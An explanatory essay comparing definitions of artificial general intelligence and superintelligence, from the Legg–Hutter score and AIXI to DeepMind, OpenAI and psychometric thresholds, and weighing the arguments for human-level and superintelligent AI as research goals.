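# AGI and superintelligence as research goals, and how to judge whether a research programme has failed

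## What AGI and superintelligence mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that roughly matches a human being across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system that far exceeds human beings across virtually all tasks, not only in a few domains such as chess. According to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), many of the largest AI organisations now treat AGI as a target for the next decade. Critics say that AGI and ASI are vague, unwise or impossible goals, and that the laboratories are wasting their money. Judging whether such a programme has failed requires knowing what success would look like, and the definitions differ so much that a single machine could meet some of them and not others.

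### Where the terms came from

The idea is older than either abbreviation. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned that such a machine could design a still better one. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had the breadth of human abilities in mind when he predicted in 1970 that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* recalls this forecast.

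Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites that paper as an early definition. The phrase became common only after the AI researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*). The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told *Scientific American* that it appealed to people who thought their field had narrowed too far, towards single-task systems like Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative, a way of telling colleagues with narrower projects that their work did not count.

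The goal has also narrowed since Minsky's day, when it included physical tasks such as greasing a car. Robots continued to struggle with doorknobs and laundry, and Mitchell observes that common definitions of AGI then dropped the physical world. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Anyone who claims that the field has kept or broken its promises has to specify which decade's promise they mean.

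The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "superintelligence" with his 2014 book of that name. Following Bostrom, Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

### Two questions that sort the definitions

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, sort definitions of AGI by two criteria. The first is whether the system must already be able to do the tasks or must be able to learn them. The second is the range of tasks, which may be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do. They built this classification to argue that AGI is a bad goal, but one can use it without accepting that argument.

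The OpenAI Charter, the company's statement of principles, defines AGI by its ability to do important human tasks, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Matching humans would not be enough to meet this definition, and the list of valuable work changes whenever the labour market does. A cruder test is financial. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2024 TechCrunch report that OpenAI and Microsoft had treated AGI as an AI able to generate $100 billion in profit. They object that narrow technologies can do very well on such a test, as the iPhone has by earning billions without any general intelligence.

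Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind also defined AGI by what a system does, but over the wider range of non-physical human tasks in general. Their "Levels of AGI" (2023) uses two scales, which *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes. Performance, or depth, is how the system compares with people on a given task. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen level of performance. The performance levels, from lowest to highest, are No AI, Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. An Emerging system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. Competent starts at the median. Virtuoso starts at the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and a Superhuman system outperforms all humans, according to the version of the scale in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion*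 (2024).

Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks, or how many, a system must perform to count as general. When Scientific American raised this gap, Morris replied that choosing the tasks is still an active area of research. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had earlier proposed a blunter rule, under which a single system would have to succeed at three of five set tasks. One of the five was making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, a test usually credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

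Hendrycks and colleagues use psychology to fill the gap. They define AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and as skilled as that of a well-educated adult, and they take their list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from about a century of test results. The list has ten domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. Each carries 10% of the total score, and only 100% counts as AGI. They leave out physical skill and professional know-how because they aim to describe one human mind rather than a whole economy. Most graduates could not get a perfect score, since it requires mastery in every domain. On the grid, this is again a definition by doing, but a tenth of the score is for learning,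 because long-term memory storage requires a system to take in new information and still have it later. Google DeepMind has since moved in a similar direction, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some scope of tasks, given its priors (what its makers built in), its experience (how much practice it has had) and how hard it is to generalise from these to the tasks. Chollet does not measure skill alone because developers can use unlimited practice data or enough built-in knowledge to produce a system that excels at one task but fails at slightly different ones. Suppose two programs with the same priors play a new game equally well, one after ten hours of practice and the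 other after ten thousand. A performance test would rate them equal, but Chollet's measure ranks the quicker learner higher. He limits the scope to human tasks, so his definition belongs with those based on learning whatever humans can learn.

### The Legg–Hutter score and universal AI

The widest range on the grid, anything at all, has a mathematical definition. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from an informal idea, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned each part of it into a symbol:

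$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The agent, $\pi$, is anything that receives observations and rewards and sends back actions, such as a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons. An environment, $\mu$, is whatever the agent interacts with, including the rule that determines the rewards and therefore the goal. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. $\Upsilon$ is the resulting score.

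The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight with every extra bit of description. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that expects simple patterns will do better on average under these weights.

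Deep Blue gets a very low score. Its expected reward in chess is very high, but chess is one term with a small weight in an infinite sum, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the other environments. Legg and Hutter compare it with a trivial learner that keeps a table of how much reward each action has brought after each observation, and chooses the best action so far nine times in ten. This learner scores higher because it can exploit at least some regularity in almost any environment.

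Most of the controversy is about the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the formula. Legg and Hutter concede a related weakness, which is that the length of a program depends on the computer it is written for, so a different choice of computer can change which of two agents scores higher. They expect the effect to be small for very capable agents, but admit that nobody has an elegant solution. They also do not know where a human would fall on the scale, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses, so the formula ranks agents but does not define a "human level".

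The score seems to measure both what an agent can do and how quickly it learns. The agent does not know in advance which environment it has entered, so it has to find out by acting, and if it finds out slowly, it misses reward in the meantime. Goldfeder and colleagues class the score as a measure of ability as opposed to adaptability, which seems only half right.

Universal AI, which Hutter called AIXI, is the agent with the highest possible Legg–Hutter score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, with a starting probability of $2^{-K(\mu)}$. After each observation, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule and chooses the action with the greatest expected future reward over the remaining hypotheses. As Genewein and colleagues point out, AIXI is optimal on the weighted average across environments, but not in every one. Because AIXI is a learning algorithm, the fair comparison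 is with a model's design and training procedure, not with a finished model.

Nobody can build it, because finding the shortest program for something requires knowing which shorter programs ever finish running, and there is no general method for determining that. The score can't be computed exactly for the same reason, so Legg and Veness (2011) approximated it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* to get a practical test.

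### Google DeepMind's thresholds

Genewein and colleagues, among them Legg and Hutter, use the score as a continuous background scale that ends in universal AI, and mark two rough points on it by comparison with people. They define AGI as a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, which they equate with Morris's Competent level. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman in many respects, because existing systems already outperform people at many things.

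The bar for ASI is far higher. It must reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so perhaps ten or more times faster. For a group of 20,000 experts, that means doing 200,000 person-years of work within about a year. The human groups may use only the technology and learning available in 2010, because otherwise they could build an ASI first and let it solve the problem.

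This broad comparison excludes AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in only one domain. It also leaves a wide gap between AGI and superintelligence. A system that matched experts at everything but never surpassed them would fall in that gap, as would one that beat every individual expert but lost to a large organisation. The second system would already count as Superhuman on Morris's scale. Genewein and colleagues considered but decided against a still stricter test, under which a system is an ASI once adding a large group of humans no longer improves its results.

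### One system under six definitions

A hypothetical system beats the median adult on 90 of 100 cognitive tests and experts on 60. It stopped learning when its training ended, so a colleague who explains a new procedure to it on Monday has to explain it again on Tuesday, and it doesn't improve with practice.

| Definition | Is it AGI? | What decides the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Genewein and colleagues | Yes | It passes the human median on most cognitive tasks |
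| Morris's levels | Probably, as Competent | No rule fixes how many tasks, or which, are enough |
| OpenAI Charter | Open | Test results do not show how much paid work it can do |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | It cannot reach 100% without long-term memory storage |
| Chollet | No | It acquires no new skills |
| Legg–Hutter score | No verdict | The score has no threshold for AGI |

The uncertain rows depend on how the definitions are read. Morris and colleagues count learning new skills among the tasks that matter. The system can't do this, so it fails their definition if learning is a condition for generality, but passes if learning is only one task in a hundred. The result under the Charter depends on which humans the system has to outperform. For paid work, the natural comparison is with people who do the work for a living, so the figure of 60 matters more than the figure of 90. Even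 60 is only a count of tests, and a job usually also involves learning things that nobody wrote down beforehand.

Hendrycks and colleagues note that a system with full marks in nine domains and zero in long-term memory storage would score 90%, which sounds close to success even though the system has what they call a form of "amnesia". They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile of domain scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead changes how the domain scores are combined, on the grounds that an extreme deficit in one faculty usually impairs the whole person. It varies an exponent, $p$, in the average. At $p = 1$ the result is the ordinary mean, and as $p$ falls, the weakest domain lowers the result further. For nine perfect domains and one empty one, the formula reduces to $0.9^{1/p}$, which gives 90% at $p = 1$, 81% at $p = 0.5$, about 35% at $p = 0.1$, and zero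 in the limit as $p$ approaches 0. The right value of $p$ depends on how far strength in one faculty can make up for the lack of another, which can't be determined by arithmetic.

The two definitions under which the answer was no would give different results if the system could work out an unfamiliar rule within a single session but forgot it afterwards. Chollet's measure would give it some credit for briefly acquiring a skill. Under the other definition, it would still score zero for long-term memory storage.

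Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, similarly tested a claim that people actually make, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a definition based on task performance, but not under definitions based on psychological profiles or learning. Economic definitions gave no answer without evidence that the systems replace labour. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so the result is more an illustration than a finding, but the definitions disagree for the same reason they do about the imagined system. They measure different quantities, and more test results will not make them agree. A laboratory could therefore announce that it had reached its goal, and a critic could deny it, without either being wrong about the facts.

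### Four senses of "unattainable"

The claim that nobody will ever reach one of these goals is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that logic or mathematics rules the goal out, that physics does, that present methods cannot get there, or that getting there would cost too much.

Universal AI is provably unattainable, because no computer of any size can run AIXI. ASI would also face mathematical limits. Genewein and colleagues cite Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. They also cite the undecidability of the halting problem, meaning that no general test can determine whether a program will ever stop. These results limit what an ASI could do, but they don't prove that ASI is impossible.

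Physics also sets limits. Signals cannot travel faster than light, erasing information takes a minimum of energy, and an experiment on a living organism can go no faster than the organism's biology allows. Genewein and colleagues caution that we can seldom tell from such limits whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible.

The claim that present methods cannot reach AGI is weaker and more common than the claim that AGI is impossible. Hendrycks and colleagues named continual learning and hallucination (the confident statement of falsehoods) as barriers that developers still had to overcome before reaching AGI. Someone who believes that today's kind of model can never overcome them is making the weaker claim. That person could be right about today's models and still be wrong to conclude that AGI is impossible, because a new method might achieve it.

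"Too costly" is the sense that depends most on the date, so a claim that uses it should give a year and a budget. Brute-force approximations to AIXI exist, and in principle they improve with more computing power, but each equal step in intelligence requires a rapidly growing amount of it. Ordinary AI work, by contrast, has been getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed task falls at least fourfold a year. If it kept falling fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

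Some arguments belong to two senses at once. A theorem may show that every method for solving some problem needs an impractical amount of computation in the worst case. The proof is mathematical, but the obstacle it describes is practical, and Genewein and colleagues observe that approximate solutions often work well with a small fraction of the worst-case computation. It is also easy to mistake an argument about one goal for an argument about another. For example, the fact that AIXI is incomputable has no bearing on whether someone can build a machine that performs as well as the median adult.

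## The case for human-level AI as the goal

The founders of AI research could not prove that a machine would match a person. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) conjectured that every feature of intelligence could in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". They wanted ten people to spend two months at Dartmouth College working out how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. The schedule looks absurd now, although they promised only a significant advance on one or more of these problems.

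Most of the field later settled for narrower work, and John McCarthy, the first-named proposer, objected. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, he granted that progress had been slow, but he complained that many colleagues had responded by redefining AI so that people would still do parts of the task that a human-level program would have to do itself.

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, another early leader of the field, proposed an "employment test" for human-level AI. It would replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. To pass Nilsson's test, programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and progress is the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. His sample of jobs, reprinted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, includes financial examiner, paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. He expected that some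 colleagues might call this far too difficult, and replied that "humans do all of those things".

Nilsson wanted researchers to build general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than automate the list one job at a time. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes him on this and adopts his goal for its own roadmap to AGI. According to *What is AGI?* (2013), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he also relaxed the test to require only the capability to automate a job, whether or not any employer used it, partly because many present jobs will disappear anyway.

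Brockman and Sutskever, in *The OpenAI Mission*, quoted the Dartmouth conjecture as the founding vision of the field, and OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, much as Nilsson did. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, defines it by a range of mental abilities instead. In a talk covered by Business Standard's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*, he said AGI would have every cognitive capability that humans have, including creativity and long-term planning.

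### The argument from the brain

The simplest reason to think human-level intelligence is possible is that humans have it. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) turned this idea into two arguments with explicit premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He uses "AI" to mean any artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is close enough to AGI that one term can cover both here.

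His emulation argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Humanity will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. An emulation of it would be an AGI.

He concludes that there will be AGI before long unless a defeater prevents it. A defeater is anything, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a loss of interest, that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

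Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Every other organ seems to fit that description, and he sees little evidence that the brain is an exception. Emulation means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He supports the second premise by appealing to physics, since a simulation can in principle follow microphysical processes as closely as one likes, and to our steadily growing ability to understand and simulate biological machines. The third premise is nearly true by definition because he measures intelligence only by behaviour. Whether the emulation would understand or feel anything is a separate question. Critics have attacked all three premises, some by arguing that no computer could do what a brain does.

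The evolutionary argument is shorter and has two premises. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do that, people can too, before long. The second premise relies on engineers having better methods, which should make them much faster. They can form a plan, test part of it and discard what fails, whereas evolution had no foresight and no intelligence to start with. Chalmers suggests adding to both premises that evolution worked "mechanically and nonmiraculously". Anyone who rejects the argument must then claim that the process needed supernatural help, something non-mechanical or an extraordinary amount of luck.

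Luck is a more serious objection than the others in that list. Suppose that intelligent life arises on only one in a billion suitable planets. Everyone who asks how hard it was for evolution to produce intelligence would still live on a planet where it had done so, just as they would if intelligence arose easily everywhere. Its evolution on Earth is therefore poor evidence that intelligence is easy to produce, though it does prove that intelligence is possible.

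### What "in principle" leaves open

Each argument depends mainly on its second premise. Few scientists would deny that the brain obeys physical law or that evolution produced it. But "humanity will have the capacity before long" combines a claim about what physics allows with a forecast of what people will manage to do, and the evidence for the claim about physics is far better. A simulation that tracked every particle in a brain would be consistent with physics but might need a computer that nobody could ever afford. A coarser simulation might be enough, but the argument does not establish how coarse it could be.

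Chalmers stipulates that "before long" means within centuries. In 2010 he said that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, and he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. In a footnote he observes that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the capacity was never there. This choice matters more than he suggests, because if humanity knew how to emulate a brain but could not pay for it, counting the shortage as a defeater would leave his conclusion true even though nobody ever built an AGI, since the conclusion holds only "absent defeaters".

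The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so physics does not require human-level thought to use as much power as a power station produces. But that figure covers only running a finished design, which evolution took billions of years to find. The arguments therefore count strongly against the claim that logic or physics rules AGI out, but hardly at all against the claims that present methods cannot reach it or that it would cost too much.

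They also do not favour the route taken by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train models on data rather than copying brains. Chalmers lists machine learning among the possible routes, along with emulation, artificial evolution and direct programming (the only one he doubted). But he adds that every route had so far proved surprisingly difficult, and that researchers who pioneered a method had repeatedly made optimistic forecasts and been disappointed. He thought the bottleneck was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. The Dartmouth proposers had also blamed programs rather than machine capacity, 55 years earlier.

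Since then, developers have made considerable progress without finding one decisive algorithm. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware multiplies the computing power available per dollar by about 1.5 each year, that spending on hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together these multiply effective computing power by roughly ten each year. They attribute most of the algorithmic gain to many small improvements and a smaller part to breakthroughs. This growth makes the forecast in Chalmers's second premise more credible than it was in 2010, but these figures measure inputs, and Genewein and colleagues say that nobody can yet tell how capabilities will grow in response.

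Hassabis is far more confident than Chalmers was. In February 2026 he expected AGI in perhaps five to eight years. By October he expected it in two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'It's Soon'*, though Kanchwala warns that outlets disagree about his earlier figures. Hassabis sees unreleased systems, so the change deserves some weight, but he also leads one of the companies in the race. The existence argument cannot support his dates, because it would be just as sound if AGI were 200 years away.

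### Why aim at the human level

One reason for a laboratory to aim for human-level AI rather than superintelligence is that people are the only working example of general intelligence. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so even if AGI is possible, the feasibility of superintelligence depends on further argument. A person can leave one job and learn another without anybody redesigning their brain. Adams and colleagues use this ability to explain what was missing from Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Moving Watson into insurance or call-centre work would have required reprogramming much of it, which they liken to performing brain surgery on someone each time that person takes up a new kind of task.

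Researchers can also measure progress towards human-level AI by comparing their systems with people. Adams and colleagues thought that a complete, fine-grained measure of general intelligence was practically impossible, so they based their roadmap on developmental psychology. It follows a human from birth to adulthood, through stages described by the psychologist Jean Piaget: first handling objects, then using language and mental images, then reasoning about classes and numbers, and finally reasoning about hypothetical events. A research group can compare its system with a child of a known age, but there is no known superintelligent being to compare it with.

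Machines have not gained abilities in this order. They solved problems that few adults can solve while robots still struggled with household objects. Experts have also overestimated what a single ability shows. MIRI recalls that Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect, and that I. J. Good still regarded grandmaster chess as a sign of near-ultraintelligence in 1976. Computers later beat the best players without gaining general intelligence. The human yardstick works only when applied to many abilities at once, which is why Nilsson listed so many jobs.

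The other reason is that matching people may be enough to secure most of the benefit. If machines can do most paid tasks, as Nilsson's goal requires, their economic effect depends less on how clever each one is than on how many copies people can afford to run. Genewein and colleagues make a version of this argument about existing systems. If computing costs keep falling at the rate they estimate, work that takes a very large budget today would be cheap within ten years. They compare the result to the mechanisation of industry, and expect some degree of it even if the best models never improve again. They add that more advanced models might need much more computing power, which would offset some of the savings. A system without the gaps in today's models should have a larger effect, since tasks that still require a person hold up the work around them.

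Hassabis claims much more. In a July 2026 essay, reported in Exame's *Abundância ou catástrofe?* (2026), he predicted faster drug discovery, new materials and sources of clean energy, and perhaps an age in which resources are no longer the main limit on human progress. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026) quotes him putting the effect at ten times that of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed. Neither report gives a calculation behind these forecasts.

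The promised scientific benefits also require a higher standard than the economic ones. A million copies of a median adult could process many insurance claims, but it is far from obvious that they would find the next theory of physics. Hassabis seems to accept this, because his proposed test for AGI, which almost no human would pass, is to train a system on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity, as Albert Einstein did by 1915. When he describes his plan as "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, solve everything else", that intelligence has to include the best that any human mind has done. Advocates who promise the benefits he describes but use Genewein and colleagues' threshold, the median human on most tasks, are promising the results of a harder goal than the one they have set.

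### Systems that are never exactly human

No AI system seems likely ever to be at human level on every task at once. In 2013, MIRI was already describing computers as vastly superhuman at some tasks, about human at others and subhuman at the rest. Hassabis calls current systems "jagged intelligences" because they can win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still make elementary mistakes when someone phrases a question in a certain way. By the time such a system matches people at its weakest task, it will be far better than them at many others. Human-level AI therefore looks like an odd goal, since the only machine that could meet it would be well above human level in most respects.

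Advocates can answer that the goal is a minimum level of ability across a broad range of tasks. Suppose that the median adult scores 1 on every task, and that a system scores 1,000 at arithmetic, 5 at translation, 0.7 at planning a month's work and 0.2 at learning a new procedure. Its average is very high, but doubling its speed at arithmetic would not raise its lowest score. The system would become an AGI when the last two scores reached 1, even if the other two never improved. Most advocates already describe the goal this way. Chalmers says "human level or greater", Adams and colleagues allow the finished system to "possibly exceed" people, and the OpenAI Charter requires it to outperform them.

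I think this reading removes most of the difficulty. It also gives researchers something definite to work on. Hassabis lists consistency, continual learning and long-term planning as missing. Current systems score low on these abilities, and winning more olympiad medals would not raise those scores. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that Shane Legg, Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, told the Financial Times in September 2026 that it was premature to declare AGI achieved. This reading also explains how he could say that even though existing systems outperform people at so much.

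A system that passed the employment test could do more jobs than any living person, even if it did each one only as well as a competent worker. MIRI doubts that any single person could pass the vocational exams for a long list of important occupations, and calls the test a bit "unfair" for that reason. Nilsson's preference for teachable systems makes it less unfair, because an ordinary person could learn a great many of those jobs, given the time. MIRI expects that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all the exams if they had a lifetime to train for each, and that an AGI could train much faster.

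Treating human level as a minimum gives up one of its attractions, which is that it seemed a natural place to stop. The definition would no longer set a point at which a laboratory's work was finished. OpenAI's language has already changed. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) keeps the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone but leaves out the Charter's definition of AGI, and he warns that a handful of companies might end up controlling superintelligence.

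## The case for superintelligence as the goal

A laboratory that treats human-level ability as a minimum has no obvious reason to stop there. Since 2024, several of the largest AI developers have named superintelligence as their goal, some alongside AGI and some instead of it.

### How the target moved

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, went furthest in making superintelligence the goal. In June 2024 he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross (Fortune, 2024). The company says on its website that it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and that its business model protects the work from short-term commercial pressure. Because it plans no other product, it should be unusually easy to tell whether the company has failed. Most AI companies could miss their stated goal and still point to a popular chatbot.

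Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a change of aim on 5 January 2025 (VentureBeat, 2025). In *Reflections*, Altman (2025) wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and was beginning to aim beyond that, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". A month earlier he had guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and would "matter much less". Time quotes him predicting "a long continuation from what we call AGI to what we call superintelligence". OpenAI had previously promised that AGI itself would bring abundance and new scientific knowledge. If AGI arrives and the world carries on much as before, those benefits have to come from something later, so the promise moved to superintelligence. OpenAI also kept its old goal, and its anniversary post from December 2025, *Ten years* (2025), still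 gives the aim as AGI that benefits all of humanity.

Others made similar announcements in 2025. Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment company SoftBank spoke in January at the White House launch of Stargate, a data-centre venture with OpenAI. He said that AGI was not the goal, and that the superintelligence to follow would solve problems nobody had expected to solve. That summer, Mark Zuckerberg put Meta's AI work under a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In November, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, proposed a "humanist superintelligence" that would serve people and stay within set limits, with medicine as an early use. A system that outperformed every doctor at diagnosis but did nothing else would not be an ASI, just as AlphaFold is not.

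The US government has since made the word official, with yet another meaning. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order's defining clause, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. That meaning covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people set, which seems to include spam filters. The order changes no statute, as the law firm Arnold & Porter pointed out in *What's In A Name?* (2026), but it gave Trump's science adviser until late November to propose a new legal definition.

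On the same day, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists its four layers of control: monitoring of what models can do, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a board committee. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". These controls do not commit any company to building an ASI, so the accord is much weaker evidence of a change of goal than Altman's post or Sutskever's company.

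### Why human level is not a ceiling

A human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on the energy a body can supply. Evolution also shaped it for survival and reproduction, not for physics or medicine. A data centre has none of these constraints, so it would be a coincidence if the best possible machine were about as intelligent as a person.

Genewein and colleagues argue more specifically that an AI has six advantages over biological intelligence because it is a program, which people can run on any sufficiently powerful computer, pause, and copy exactly. The advantages, all of which grow with computing power, are faster input and output, faster internal processing, larger memory, freedom to change hardware, exact replication, and rapid sharing of experience.

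Current language models can take in several books in seconds, and a more powerful machine can take in more. Extra computing power also speeds up reasoning, either by finishing each step sooner or by following many lines of thought at once. Following many lines at once only helps when the work divides into independent parts. A thousand processors can check a thousand candidate proofs simultaneously, but they can't start on the second half of an argument before the first half exists. Genewein and colleagues expect machines to have a major advantage over people even with diminishing returns, since people have no comparable way to speed up their brains.

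A larger machine can also hold more in working memory while it reasons, whereas a person has to write things down and look them up again. And an AI can move to a faster or more efficient computer as soon as somebody builds one, without relearning anything.

Exact copying probably matters most. Training a surgeon takes many years, and training a second takes just as long. The developers of an AI can copy both the program and everything it has learned, so a second instance needs only the computing power to run it, and doubling the computing power doubles the number of instances. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective computing power kept growing tenfold a year for another decade, it would be ten billion times greater. That would be enough to replace each instance running today with more instances than there are people on Earth. They present this as a hypothetical, not a forecast.

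These copies can pool their experience. If a thousand of them work for a day, their developers can train the model on a thousand days of records. If the copies are identical, developers can instead average the changes that learning makes to each copy and apply the average to all of them. More computing power lets developers run more copies and train on more of their experience. A thousand copies still learn less than a thousand times as much as one, because copies that do similar work learn many of the same things. Genewein and colleagues also warn that a record of another agent's actions may not show what caused what. For example, if a doctor gives a drug only to patients who already look gravely ill, an AI that sees only the prescriptions and the deaths might conclude that the drug kills people.

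Digital machines have disadvantages too. Analogue computation could in principle use less energy. Neil Lawrence, whose work Genewein and colleagues discuss, argues that people form deep abstractions because they can take in and express so little information compared with what their brains process. A machine without that bottleneck might never need such abstractions and so never acquire them. Machines seem to learn some of them from human data, but Genewein and colleagues do not know whether they learn enough.

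They conclude that AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if large collectives of AI systems count. The six advantages mostly multiply an ability that a system already has. It is very plausible that a million AGIs with these advantages would outproduce a million people, but less obvious that they would have ideas no person could have. Advocates who expect AGIs to lead to ASI often appeal to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems.

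### Problems that people may be unable to solve

Altman wants superintelligence because "we can do anything else" with it, and he expects it to speed up science far beyond what people could manage alone. A more careful version of this argument is that problems such as ageing have resisted generations of researchers, and some of them may remain unsolved because solving them requires holding more in mind at once than any person can. Adding more researchers of human ability would then achieve little, and a more capable mind might be the only way forward. Nobody can tell in advance which problems are like this, but a reasonable chance of solving even one of them could be worth a great deal.

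Progress is sometimes limited by something other than intelligence, though. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however clever the drug's designer is. Some of the hoped-for benefits may also not require an ASI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He adds that his father died of a disease for which a cure came only a few years later. This is a powerful reason to want progress soon, but his prediction is about AI in general. If many copies of an AGI could find those cures, the case for superintelligence has to rest on whatever they could not do.

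Some people doubt that there is a real choice between the two goals, because the owner of the first AGI could set copies of it to work on a successor, and a company that stopped at AGI would expect its rivals to carry on. This prediction is plausible, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is good to build. The expectation that rivals will carry on gives each company a reason not to stop alone, and also gives companies and governments a reason to seek a limit that binds all of them.

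Safe Superintelligence also argues that aiming directly at superintelligence lets a company be careful, because it has no products to launch. It intends to advance "capabilities as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". If safety research progresses more slowly than capabilities research, the company can keep this promise only by holding back its work on capabilities.

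### The demand for a prohibition

Opponents of the goal have backed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank on risks from technology. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly supports building it. The statement has since received more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

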